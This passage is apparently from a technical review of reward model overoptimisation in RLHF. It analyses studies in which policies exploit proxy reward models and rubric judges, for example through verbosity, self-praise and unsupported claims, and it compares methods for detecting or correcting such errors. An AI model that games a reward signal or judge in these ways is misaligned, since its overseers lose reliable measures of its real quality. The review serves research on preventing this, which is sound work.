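The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$, so with $a=1$ and $b=0.2$ the peak is at $d=2.5$, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or $n\approx 1{,}400$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

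Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, which makes the peak later and higher. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, however. Reinforcement learning reached the same improvement as best-of-$n$, and the same decline, at a much larger KL divergence. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that increase KL divergence but affect neither reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

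The curves show that gold reward falls at a large distance, but not that unfamiliar responses cause the fall. Selecting responses for high proxy reward is enough to create a gap between proxy and gold reward. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are Gaussian with variances of 1 and 0.25, responses with a proxy reward 3 points above the mean have gold rewards that average 2.4 points above the mean. The gap grows with stronger selection, even if every response is familiar.

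This kind of noise never makes the gold reward fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the reward model failing outside its training distribution. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. This explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested from the curves, because $d$ describes a whole policy and not how unfamiliar any one response is.

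If the explanation is right, collecting fresh comparisons from the trained policy should delay the fall in gold reward. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold reward. This assumes that the constants stay the same across rounds and that the distances from each round sum to the total.

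*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, which do not train a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. The form of curve used for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse. Length is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although smaller models relied on it more heavily.

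### An outlier test for individual responses

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, moved from whole policies to single responses. Their reward model, InfoRM, forces each response through a narrow channel before scoring it. An encoder turns the response $x$ into a Gaussian distribution over short vectors, the software draws a vector $s$ from it, and a small network $g$ converts $s$ into a reward. For a preferred response $x_w$ and a rejected one $x_l$, training maximises

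$$\log\sigma\big(g(s_w)-g(s_l)\big)-\eta\sum_{x\in\{x_w,x_l\}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The second term penalizes the encoder for every bit of information it puts into $s$, so the encoder should keep mainly what helps predict people's choices. Miao and colleagues call the space of these vectors the latent space.

They then encode a large set of responses from the starting model and compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the vectors. For a new response, the Mahalanobis distance is

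$$D_M(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}.$$

Mahalanobis distance measures distance in units of the usual spread in each direction. Suppose the starting model's vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response at $(2,0)$ has a distance of 2, and one at $(0,1)$ has a distance of 10, although the second is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance.

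If the vectors are Gaussian, $D_M^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per coordinate, which gives the probability that the starting model would produce a response at least as far from the mean. In two dimensions that probability is $e^{-D_M^2/2}$, or 14% for the first response and practically zero for the second. Miao and colleagues flag a response when the probability is below 1%. The share of flagged responses is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

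In principle, the starting model should have a MOP of about 1%. But Miao and colleagues discard its more extreme responses before fitting the Gaussian, which narrows the fitted spread. They also apply a further mapping that makes hacked responses easier to tell apart. A MOP of 10% is therefore hard to interpret alone, and comparing checkpoints or methods is more informative.

The experiments used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with prompts from 15 datasets. There was no gold reward, so GPT-4 identified hacked responses from signs of excessive caution, off-target answers, and verbose or repetitive text. In plots for all four models, the hacked responses lay far from the starting model's responses, while the trained policies' other responses stayed close to them. During training on an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply, and the policy's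 win rate against the starting model fell later in training.

This is better evidence than a KL curve because it separates hacked from normal responses within the same trained policy. But it depends heavily on the distance measure. Hacked and normal responses overlapped under Euclidean and cosine distance in the same latent space. In the latent space of a standard reward model, the outliers were more scattered and didn't reliably correspond to hacking. Unfamiliarity in general was therefore not enough to identify the failures.

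A drift in style could produce much of the result. GPT-4's criteria describe visible changes in style, such as longer or more cautious text, so any measure that responds to style would tend to match GPT-4's labels. Policies trained on the standard reward model also wrote much longer answers than those trained on InfoRM. Comparing hacked and normal responses of equal length would help show how much of the result comes from style.

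The test could also flag justified changes. The starting model was trained on ShareGPT conversations, and the reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A policy that learns to refuse dangerous requests moves away from the starting model's usual responses, perhaps towards ones that are common in the reward model's training data. MOP measures distance from the starting model's responses, not from that training data. It uses neither the reference policy's log-probabilities nor the final reward, so it can't show whether the two models disagree.

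### When the reward model has a different history

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) kept the starting policy fixed and varied the reward model. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. They first had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses from this policy. A reward model's accuracy on the paper's benchmark correlated at 0.87 with how well its chosen responses did on mathematics, coding and other tasks.

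They then trained the policy by PPO against 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained by DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. Most decent reward models brought the PPO policy to about the DPO level, with little difference between moderate and good ones. But reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the policy, even though some of them had top benchmark scores. Reward models whose training prompts differed from those used in PPO also did much worse.

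Malik and colleagues describe this as a mismatch of lineage. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training, so the mismatch is not between independently trained base models. For practical reasons, the team used only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer.

The contrast with best-of-16 fits the idea that reward models fail on unfamiliar responses. Best-of-16 only returns responses that the starting policy wrote, while PPO can move far beyond them. A reward model with a different history might score the starting policy's responses accurately and still give poor guidance once the policy changes. However, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run, so if a policy improved and later declined, its score would reflect its peak. Many of the mismatched runs never improved much even at their best checkpoints, so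 they don't look like the rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' curves.

The scale of the rewards could be part of the reason. At the same KL coefficient, a reward model with widely spread scores puts more optimisation pressure on the policy than one with narrowly spread scores. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues lowered the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325, but that is a small change.

In Malik and colleagues' experiments, reward models related to the policy produced better policies, even though related models probably share more errors. This complicates the case for choosing a reward model unlike the policy in the hope that its errors will show up as disagreement. However, they compared training results rather than response rankings, so the mismatched pairs may have disagreed no more than the matched ones.

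### A correlation that training breaks

In the earlier padding example, the reward model was accurate on the reference policy's responses but not on an optimised policy's. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by this kind of failure. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and optimising the proxy must produce a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy's.

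Now suppose that half of the policy's ordinary answers deserve a reward of 1 and the other half −1, and that the reward model scores them all correctly. The padded answers, again 0.1% of the total, deserve −1 but score 5.

| Policy | Padded answers | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 | +0.98 |
| KL optimum, $\beta=1$ | 8.8% | 1.13 | 0.61 | −0.20 |
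| KL optimum, $\beta=0.5$ | 85% | 4.41 | −0.71 | −0.98 |

At $\beta=1$ the correlation is already negative, but this isn't reward hacking under the definition because the policy is much better than before. At $\beta=0.5$ the definition is met. Throughout the example, each answer's score stays the same and no new kind of answer appears. The correlation breaks down only because the proportions of the answers change, so a breakdown isn't evidence that the reward model is scoring unfamiliar text.

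The definition also leads to a guarantee. Let $P$ and $T$ be the proxy and true rewards, standardised under the reference policy, with correlation $r>0$. Then $P=rT+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,U$, where $U$ has mean zero and variance one under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument behind the earlier density-ratio bound, a new policy's average of $U$ is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[T]\ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\Big).$$

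The true reward must improve if the gain in proxy reward exceeds the second term. In the example, the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.59 at $\beta=1$, close to the actual 0.61, but guarantees no improvement at $\beta=0.5$. The weight of the penalty depends on $r$, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes in restating the method, so the policy should stay closer to the reference policy when the correlation is weaker. A developer needs some true rewards to estimate $r$.

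*Correlated Proxies* tested $\chi^2$ penalties in simulated environments used to study reward hacking. For tasks with many steps, the penalty compares how often the trained and reference policies reach each situation and take each action there. This penalty gave a higher true reward than the usual penalty on action probabilities in every environment, and its results depended less on the penalty's strength than those of a KL version. The experiments support limiting the trained policy's distance from the reference policy, but any effective limit also reduces total optimisation. They don't test whether disagreement between the reward model and the reference policy would identify the harmful actions.

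### The same divergence with language-model judges

Many developers now replace the learned reward model with a language model judge that grades each response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. Because the judge can explain its marks, it might seem harder to exploit than a reward model that outputs one number.

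In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the same responses. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the training reward diverged from the panel's in the familiar way, rising steeply while the panel's reward improved much less and levelled off.

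Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected. They call this the exploitation rate.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The difference in medicine also appeared on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy was still improving at the end. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which compares the training reward with an independent measure of quality, also finds that hacking starts late in training. Exploitation rose about as much in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as in the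 one with 7 billion. Gao and colleagues had similarly found that policy size made little difference.

The grading errors don't suggest that the policy moved into unfamiliar kinds of response. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit. In 36% the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, in 35% it credited something the response had left unstated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. These shares hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors. The policy seems to have learned to give more of the kinds of answer that the judge had misgraded from the start. Such broad categories could hide some change, but the divergence evidently doesn't require unusual responses.

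More accurate grading did not solve the problem either. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The rubrics put 90% of their weight on including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and the trained policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The panel's ratings fell most for conciseness, so a dislike of long answers may explain part of the reversal, though it explains the additional false claims less convincingly.

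Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning signal in the policy's own probabilities. They show the policy the rubric $C$, let it write a response $y$, and then measure how much less probable that response becomes when they remove the rubric:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,C)}\left[\frac{\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x,C)}{|y|}\right],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. A value near zero means that the policy already writes as if it could see the rubric. Within each of the four main runs, $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward. High correlations are easy to get when two curves both rise and then flatten, so the timing is more impressive. $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward in every run, while the reward from GPT-4o-mini was still rising at the end. A separate check indicated that response length didn't produce the result, though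 there was only one run per setting.

This gives some support to the idea that a policy's log-probabilities contain information about quality that the judge's score lacks. But $\Delta$ compares the current policy with itself under two prompts, so it doesn't measure distance from the reference policy or disagreement with the judge.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately introduced a reward error by training Qwen3-4B on a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response contained a chosen shortcut, such as self-praise. The bonus is the only difference between the judge's score and the training reward, so length or general style drift can't account for the gap between them. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. For each, the table gives the step at which hacking began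 and an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the shortcut was more common in successful answers.

| Shortcut | Task | Odds ratio | Hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instruction following | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Fixed format | Instruction following | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Specific words | Health | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Blessing phrases | Health | 1.02 | Step 68 |
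| Specific words | Instruction following | 1.09 | Step 116 |

Across only six settings, the rank correlation between the odds ratio and the starting step is −0.83. The policy was quickest to exploit shortcuts that already accompanied good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that it never found the other two because the behaviours were too rare, which fits the earlier analysis of how slowly training acts on improbable responses. The earliest failures were therefore close to what the policy already did well, so distance and disagreement would probably give little warning of them.

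The damage also varied. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without a bonus scored 47.4. A bonus for self-praise lowered the policy's score to 36.1, while bonuses for blessing phrases and specific words lowered it to 43.2 and 44.4, respectively. If the benchmark stands in for the true reward, only self-praise meets the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, although the other two bonuses removed most of the policy's improvement.

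### Separating distance from disagreement

Strong optimisation makes distance and disagreement hard to tell apart. Best-of-$n$ with a large $n$ returns only responses with high proxy rewards. If all of them have a standardised reward of about 3, their PACS is about 3 when their log-probability is average and 5 when it is two standard deviations below average. PACS then varies only with the log-probability, so if high-PACS responses contain more errors, distance could explain this just as well as disagreement could.

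Separating the two requires responses with every combination of probability and reward:

| | Low proxy reward | High proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probable under the reference policy | Disagree | Agree |
| Improbable under the reference policy | Agree | Disagree |

If distance is what matters, the reward model should make larger errors throughout the bottom row. Disagreement has an additional effect if moving from a low to a high reward increases overrating more among improbable responses than among probable ones. Comparing only the two cells in the bottom row can't show this, because noise alone makes high-scoring responses overrated on average. The responses would also need to be similar in length.

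Gao and colleagues had what such a test needs, since they could compute a gold reward, a proxy reward and a reference log-probability for any response. Mahmoud and colleagues could run it with the panel's verdicts. Wang and colleagues could use their two scores, which show exactly which responses the bonus overrated. Miao and colleagues would first need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on recognising familiar signs of hacking. Malik and colleagues would also need to check individual responses, because their task scores describe whole policies.

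## What happens when disputed examples are labelled, dropped or sought out

Another way to test whether disagreement points to reward errors is to correct the labels on disputed examples and see whether this improves a policy more than correcting the same number of random ones. Several groups have run experiments of roughly this kind, but their recommendations conflict, with some asking a better judge to label disputed examples, some leaving them out, and others training on them first.

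### Labelling the conflicts

Liu and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, built their two measures of disagreement into a training method. They call it Selective Human-in-the-loop Feedback via Conflict-Aware Sampling (SHF-CAS). One round has five steps:

1. For each training prompt, sample several responses from the policy and compute Kendall's tau between their log-probabilities and their rewards.
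2. If tau is below a cut-off, compute the PACS of every response. If the mean exceeds a second cut-off, add the prompt and all its responses to the conflict set.
3. If the set is larger than the feedback budget, keep the examples with the highest mean PACS.
4. Ask people to judge the set, and fine-tune the reward model on their judgements.
5. Train the policy on all the prompts with the refined reward model.

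The next round starts from the trained policy, which has learned from the reward model's scores and so will tend to agree with any errors that the first round missed. In the earlier padding example, the reference policy padded 0.1% of its answers and the optimal policy at $\beta=0.5$ padded 96%. Padded answers were highly rewarded but rare before training, so the reward model and the policy clearly conflicted. Training made these answers common, which removed the conflict even though the reward model's error remained. Comparing each new reward model with the original reference policy would avoid this problem.

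The main experiments ran for one round with no budget limit, so they don't test later rounds or the third step. For the safety task, Liu and colleagues used the two Pythia models described earlier, which they had fine-tuned on different categories of harm. For the helpfulness task, they used Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and gave each model a different 30% of the data, with a 10% overlap in prompts.

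Either a stronger reward model or GPT-4o did the labelling, with no human labellers. Liu and colleagues then graded the final policies with the same stronger reward model, which they treat as the gold reward. Ordinary PPO with the original reward model scored 3.92 on safety, where lower is safer, and −2.32 on helpfulness, where higher is better. RSO, which filters sampled responses by their proxy reward, scored 2.84 on safety and −1.02 on helpfulness.

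The most informative baseline replaces the conflicts with the same number of randomly chosen examples. The table shows the gold reward for each cut-off on mean PACS.

| Task and cut-off | Random, reward-model judge | SHF-CAS, reward-model judge | Random, GPT-4o judge | SHF-CAS, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, 1.4 | 2.27 | 1.59 | 2.04 | 1.31 |
| Safety, 1.5 | 2.29 | 1.60 | 1.89 | 1.21 |
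| Safety, 1.6 | −0.64 | −2.90 | −1.46 | −3.53 |
| Helpfulness, 1.0 | 0.22 | 2.33 | 0.24 | 2.35 |
| Helpfulness, 1.2 | 0.51 | 2.31 | 0.56 | 2.18 |
| Helpfulness, 1.5 | 1.03 | 3.36 | 1.06 | 3.31 |

SHF-CAS beat random selection in all 12 comparisons, the most direct evidence that disagreement between a reference policy and a reward model identifies examples worth labelling. Beating random selection is not trivial, since Gleave and Irving failed to do so when they used disagreement within an ensemble to choose which comparisons to label.

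However, much of the improvement over PPO came from adding new labels, regardless of how the examples were chosen. With the reward-model judge and the highest cut-off, random examples account for about two-thirds of the total gain on safety and 59% on helpfulness. The safety result is unsurprising because the reward model had trained on only 8 of the 19 categories of harm, and a random sample also covers the other 11. Either method would have less to correct in a reward model with fewer gaps.

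Results improve at higher cut-offs with both conflict-based and random selection, even though higher cut-offs select fewer examples. Liu and colleagues take this as support for targeting the most extreme conflicts, but raising the cut-off only makes the random examples fewer, not more extreme. At lower cut-offs, fine-tuning on a large set of labels may have moved the reward model too far from its earlier training, or the runs may simply have varied. The main text reports no repeated runs or error bars.

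SHF-CAS's lead over random selection is a better measure of the cut-off's effect. With the reward-model judge, the lead on helpfulness was 2.11 at a cut-off of 1.0 and 2.33 at 1.5, so stricter selection added very little. The lead on safety grew from 0.68 to 2.26, but all of the growth came between cut-offs of 1.5 and 1.6.

Using one reward model as both judge and grader could inflate the scores, since the refined reward model may learn the grader's quirks. In the GPT-4o columns, where the judge and grader differ, SHF-CAS still leads by similar amounts, which removes much of this concern. Policies trained on GPT-4o's labels got better safety grades than policies trained on the grader's own labels in all six cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o has a different safety preference, but that would more likely lower the grades.

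The disagreement they report after training is harder to accept. The incompatible figures noted earlier, a mean PACS of 0.0003 and a tau of 0.0019, are for the SHF-CAS policy at a cut-off of 1.4 on safety. The policy could have produced them by giving identical responses each time it answered the same prompt, but only if it did so for all but about one prompt in 3,000. Where the responses were identical, every deviation from the mean would be zero, and software that guards against division by zero would return zero for both measures. This still wouldn't explain the equally puzzling figures for PPO on helpfulness.

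The text and the table also conflict. According to the text, tau decreases slightly on the safety task as the cut-off rises, but in the table it increases from 0.0019 to 0.34 for SHF-CAS with the reward-model judge. None of this changes the gold rewards, but it is a good reason to replicate the work.

Liu and colleagues don't compare SHF-CAS with selection by the reward model's own uncertainty, or with choosing prompts from the missing categories of harm. Their results show that conflicts are better than random examples, but a developer might be able to find equally useful examples without the reference policy.

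### Dropping prompts that the reward model misjudges

In 2024, Lu and colleagues built ten policies and ten reward models of increasing quality from Llama 2 7B, using questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites, and ran PPO on the pairings. A better policy or a better reward model improved the final answers up to a point, after which improving either made no further difference. This plateau led them to study disagreement between the reward model and the policy.

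Lu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's errors on the policy's own responses, which produced the 35 to 40% mismatch with people's choices described earlier. The mismatch rate was almost the same when they started from Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. They don't report how often two annotators agreed, so part of the mismatch may come from pairs on which people differ. Still, the results improved significantly when they removed the instructions that showed a mismatch and repeated the training.

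SEAM, their automatic measure, finds such prompts without human labels. It has three versions, which differ in the source of the worse answers. In one, GPT-4 writes 30 worse answers to each question. Another uses good answers to 30 similar questions, and the third alters text with adversarial attacks until the reward model overrates it.

By definition, SEAM weights each misjudgement by the answer's probability under the policy. The implementation uses the average log-probability per token instead, which reverses the effect. Suppose the reward model overrates two bad answers by 1 each, and their average log-probabilities are −1 and −3. They contribute −1 and −3 to the total, and the prompts with the lowest totals are the ones to remove. The less probable answer therefore counts three times as much, although under the definition it should count less.

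Removing the 20% of prompts with the lowest SEAM improved RLHF results by 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. Of the texts used to compute SEAM, GPT-4's answers worked best and adversarial text worst. The average log-probability per token was −1.81 for GPT-4's answers and below −9 for the adversarial text. This text reliably fooled the reward model, but the policy would almost never generate it. Each PPO run lasted only 200 steps, so the adversarial text's poor performance fits the earlier analysis, in which errors on very improbable responses do little harm in short training.

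SEAM may depend more on the prompts than on how well a particular policy and reward model match. Lu and colleagues computed it for three pairs of models of different quality. The 20% of prompts with the lowest scores overlapped by 64 to 72% between pairs, compared with 20% expected by chance. Either some questions are hard for any reward model, or models built from Llama 2 7B have the same gaps.

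In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues kept the same low-scoring prompts and wrote five extra training examples for each, for both the policy and the reward model. This worked 4% better than standard augmentation and about as well as augmenting every prompt. Prompts of this kind were therefore useful both to remove and to augment. Removing them makes sense for a developer who has no better training signal for them, but the policy then learns nothing about those questions.

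### Choosing pairs by how much the policy has left to learn

The choice of examples matters even more in DPO and similar methods, which train a policy directly on preference pairs. Since the implicit and external margins of a pair match at the optimum, a gap between them suggests that the policy still has something to learn from the pair. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, first consider the plain difference between the margins and then replace it with a measure they call alignment potential:

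$$M_+=m_r-m_\pi,\qquad M_{AP}=|m_r|-|m_\pi|.$$

Here $m_r$ is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other, and $m_\pi$ is the same difference in implicit rewards. The two measures agree unless the policy prefers the response that the reward model ranks lower. Suppose the reward margin is 6.2:

| Policy's view of the pair | Implicit margin | $M_+$ | $M_{AP}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
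| Same preference | +5.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Undecided | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Opposite preference | −5.5 | 11.7 | 0.7 |

The bottom row is a real pair in which the reward model preferred the wrong answer. Its $M_+$ is nearly seven times the dataset's average, so a developer who selected pairs by $M_+$ would have trained on the error. Its alignment potential is below the average of 1.3. Selecting by alignment potential favours pairs on which the reward model has a clear preference and the policy has hardly any, and leaves out pairs on which the two strongly contradict each other.

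To check that this removes errors, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4 to relabel the top 10% of pairs by each measure. GPT-4's labels matched the reward model's notably more often on the pairs chosen by alignment potential. GPT-4's labels can also be wrong, but this is some evidence for Liu and colleagues' claim that reward errors are more common among strong contradictions than among other pairs.

Huang and colleagues replace the usual implicit reward, which is zero before training, with the starting policy's average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant. They therefore compare a reward model's scores with a reference policy's log-probabilities, much as PACS does. SHF-CAS sends the strongest contradictions to a judge, while selection by alignment potential leaves them out of training.

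Huang and colleagues tested the selection on about 60,000 pairs labelled by the reward model ArmoRM. They trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B chat models on the top 40% of pairs and compared them with models trained on a random 40%. Training on the selected pairs gave a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of conversational ability, by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points.

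A further experiment shows how much it helps to use the policy's probabilities as well as the reward margin. The models rewrote existing prompts and answered them, and ArmoRM labelled the answers. Huang and colleagues then added 10,000 of the new pairs, chosen by either reward margin or alignment potential, to 10,000 original ones. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy.

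| Model and training method | 10,000 more ordinary pairs | Chosen by reward margin | Chosen by alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 35.0 | 31.4 | 35.4 |
| Llama, SimPO | 28.5 | 32.6 | 34.6 |
| Gemma, DPO | 56.4 | 56.0 | 56.6 |
| Gemma, SimPO | 53.5 | 61.0 | 60.9 |

Taking the policy into account added 4.0 and 2.0 points for Llama but made almost no difference for Gemma. With DPO, the selected pairs were hardly better than more ordinary ones. The policy's log-probabilities provide some useful information, but how much they help depends heavily on the model and the training method.

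Huang and colleagues also prove that training on strong contradictions can speed up learning, assuming that the labels reflect the true rewards and that the policy has a separate adjustable score for each of $K$ responses. Training on a random pair multiplies the policy's squared error by $1-1/K$ on average. Training on the pair with the largest $|m_r-m_\pi|$ multiplies it by at most $1-2/K$, so it takes less than half as many steps. Strong contradictions have the largest $|m_r-m_\pi|$, so they are the best pairs to train on when the labels are correct. Huang and colleagues avoid them only because a reward model's labels may be wrong.

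Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, train on pairs whose labels contradict the model's preferences, though they describe the method as a search for difficult pairs. They take a model already trained by DPO, compute its implicit margin for every pair in a dataset, and keep the 10% with the smallest margins. They argue that DPO learns most from pairs with margins near zero, where the policy scores the two responses about equally. This assumes that no margin is negative. The ranking uses the sign, so the pairs where the model disagrees most strongly with the label come first. If the model disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, which is quite possible, every selected pair is a contradiction.

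The selection worked fairly well. Qi and colleagues trained reward models on the chosen 10% of four datasets. On RewardBench, these models scored 1.3 to 4.0 points higher than models trained on a random 10%, and up to 2.8 points higher than models trained on pairs chosen by SDPO, a method that combines the policy's margin with the reward model's uncertainty. In three of the four cases, models trained on the full dataset scored higher than those trained on the chosen 10%. Policies trained by DPO on the chosen data had length-controlled win rates about one point higher than those trained on randomly selected data.

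With one dataset, choosing examples this way may have made the reward model less accurate on reasoning questions. The model trained on the chosen 10% of Skywork's data was right on 61% of those in RewardBench, compared with 63% for random selection and 84% for the full dataset.

The source of the labels helps reconcile the two recommendations. In Huang and colleagues' data, the labels come from the reward model whose errors are the concern, so a contradiction may well be that model's mistake. Qi and colleagues used existing datasets, one labelled by people and the others by various automated procedures. Where those labels are mostly right, a contradiction is more likely to be the policy's mistake, and training on it corrects the policy.

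### Judging by what the reward model has seen

A reference policy's probabilities are only an indirect guide to whether the reward model had enough data on a response. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, estimate this more directly. They train one model with two outputs. One is a reward, and the other is a probability distribution over the next token in the reward model's training data. A token is supported if this distribution gives it a probability above zero. (A language model gives every token some probability, so in practice the test needs a small threshold.)

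During reinforcement learning, Dai and colleagues' method gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value and computes the values of supported tokens in the usual way. They prove that once the policy has stopped using unsupported tokens, the values of the supported ones are the same as they would be without this penalty. A KL penalty does not guarantee this. If the reference policy rarely refuses dangerous requests but the human comparisons contain many refusals, the KL penalty discourages refusals even though the reward model was trained on plenty of them. Dai and colleagues' method would not penalize them.

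To test the idea, they collected responses throughout training and paired them with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold reward model on 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when they contained unsupported tokens. This suggests that the proxy fails on text unlike its training data. But unsupported responses became more common as training went on, and later policies have had longer to learn whatever the proxy overrates. Comparing both kinds of response from the same stage of training would show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity.

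The test is also strict with long responses, because a single unsupported token makes the whole response unsupported. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, 26% of 300-token responses will contain at least one unsupported token.

In principle, measuring support could distinguish two types of conflict that PACS does not. In Liu and colleagues' examples, a safe answer about violence and a harmful answer about dumping chemicals were both improbable and highly rewarded. The reward model had trained on the topic of violence but not on environmental damage, so a measure based on its training data might accept the first answer and reject the second. But it might accept the second as well, because that answer consists of ordinary instructions about containers and gloves, and each token could look familiar in its context.

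In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send unfamiliar cases to an LLM judge instead of penalising them. Their reward model reads a prompt with two responses and outputs a preference $g$ and an uncertainty $u$, which grows as the pair becomes less like the training pairs. The method resembles the Bayesian linear head described earlier, but it works on pairs, so the arbitrary zero point of the rewards has no effect. The predicted log-odds are $g/u$, so with $g=3$ the model is 95% confident when $u=1$ and 73% when $u=3$.

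When $u$ exceeds a threshold, a language model that reasons at length judges which response is better or declares a tie. Its verdict goes directly into the policy update, and the reward model is not retrained. Xu and colleagues don't send a pair to this judge just because $g$ is near zero, since people may be evenly split on such pairs and the judge would then add little.

On two benchmarks, the reward model's accuracy fell as $u$ rose. The very small p-values rule out chance but don't measure how strong the relationship is. Sending the judge the most uncertain pairs gave higher accuracy and better policies than sending it the same number of random pairs. Strong judges can be much more accurate than reward models on difficult pairs. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better response may have the less appealing style, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time, compared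 with 46.6% for a leading Skywork reward model.

Selecting examples by uncertainty and selecting them by policy–reward disagreement have both beaten random selection, so a developer would want to compare the two at the same number of judge calls. The two methods should find partly different errors. If hurried annotators taught a reward model to favour copied sentences, its uncertainty about such text could be low, but a reference policy that rarely copies would disagree with it. If the policy and the reward model both favour a false answer on an unfamiliar topic, they don't disagree, but the reward model's uncertainty may be high.

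### How the labels decide the best treatment

The treatments can also be compared using the earlier illustration, in which the policy ranks 70% of pairs correctly and the reward model 75%. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of pairs and makes errors unrelated to those of either model. The table gives the share of wrong labels in the resulting training data.

| Treatment | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
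|---|---|---|
| Use the reward model's label for every pair | 25% | 25% |
| Drop the disputed pairs | 12.5% | 24% |
| Ask the judge about the disputed pairs | 11.5% | 21.5% |
| Ask the judge about equally many random pairs | 19% | 23% |
| Train only on disputed pairs, with the reward model's labels | 44% | 33% |

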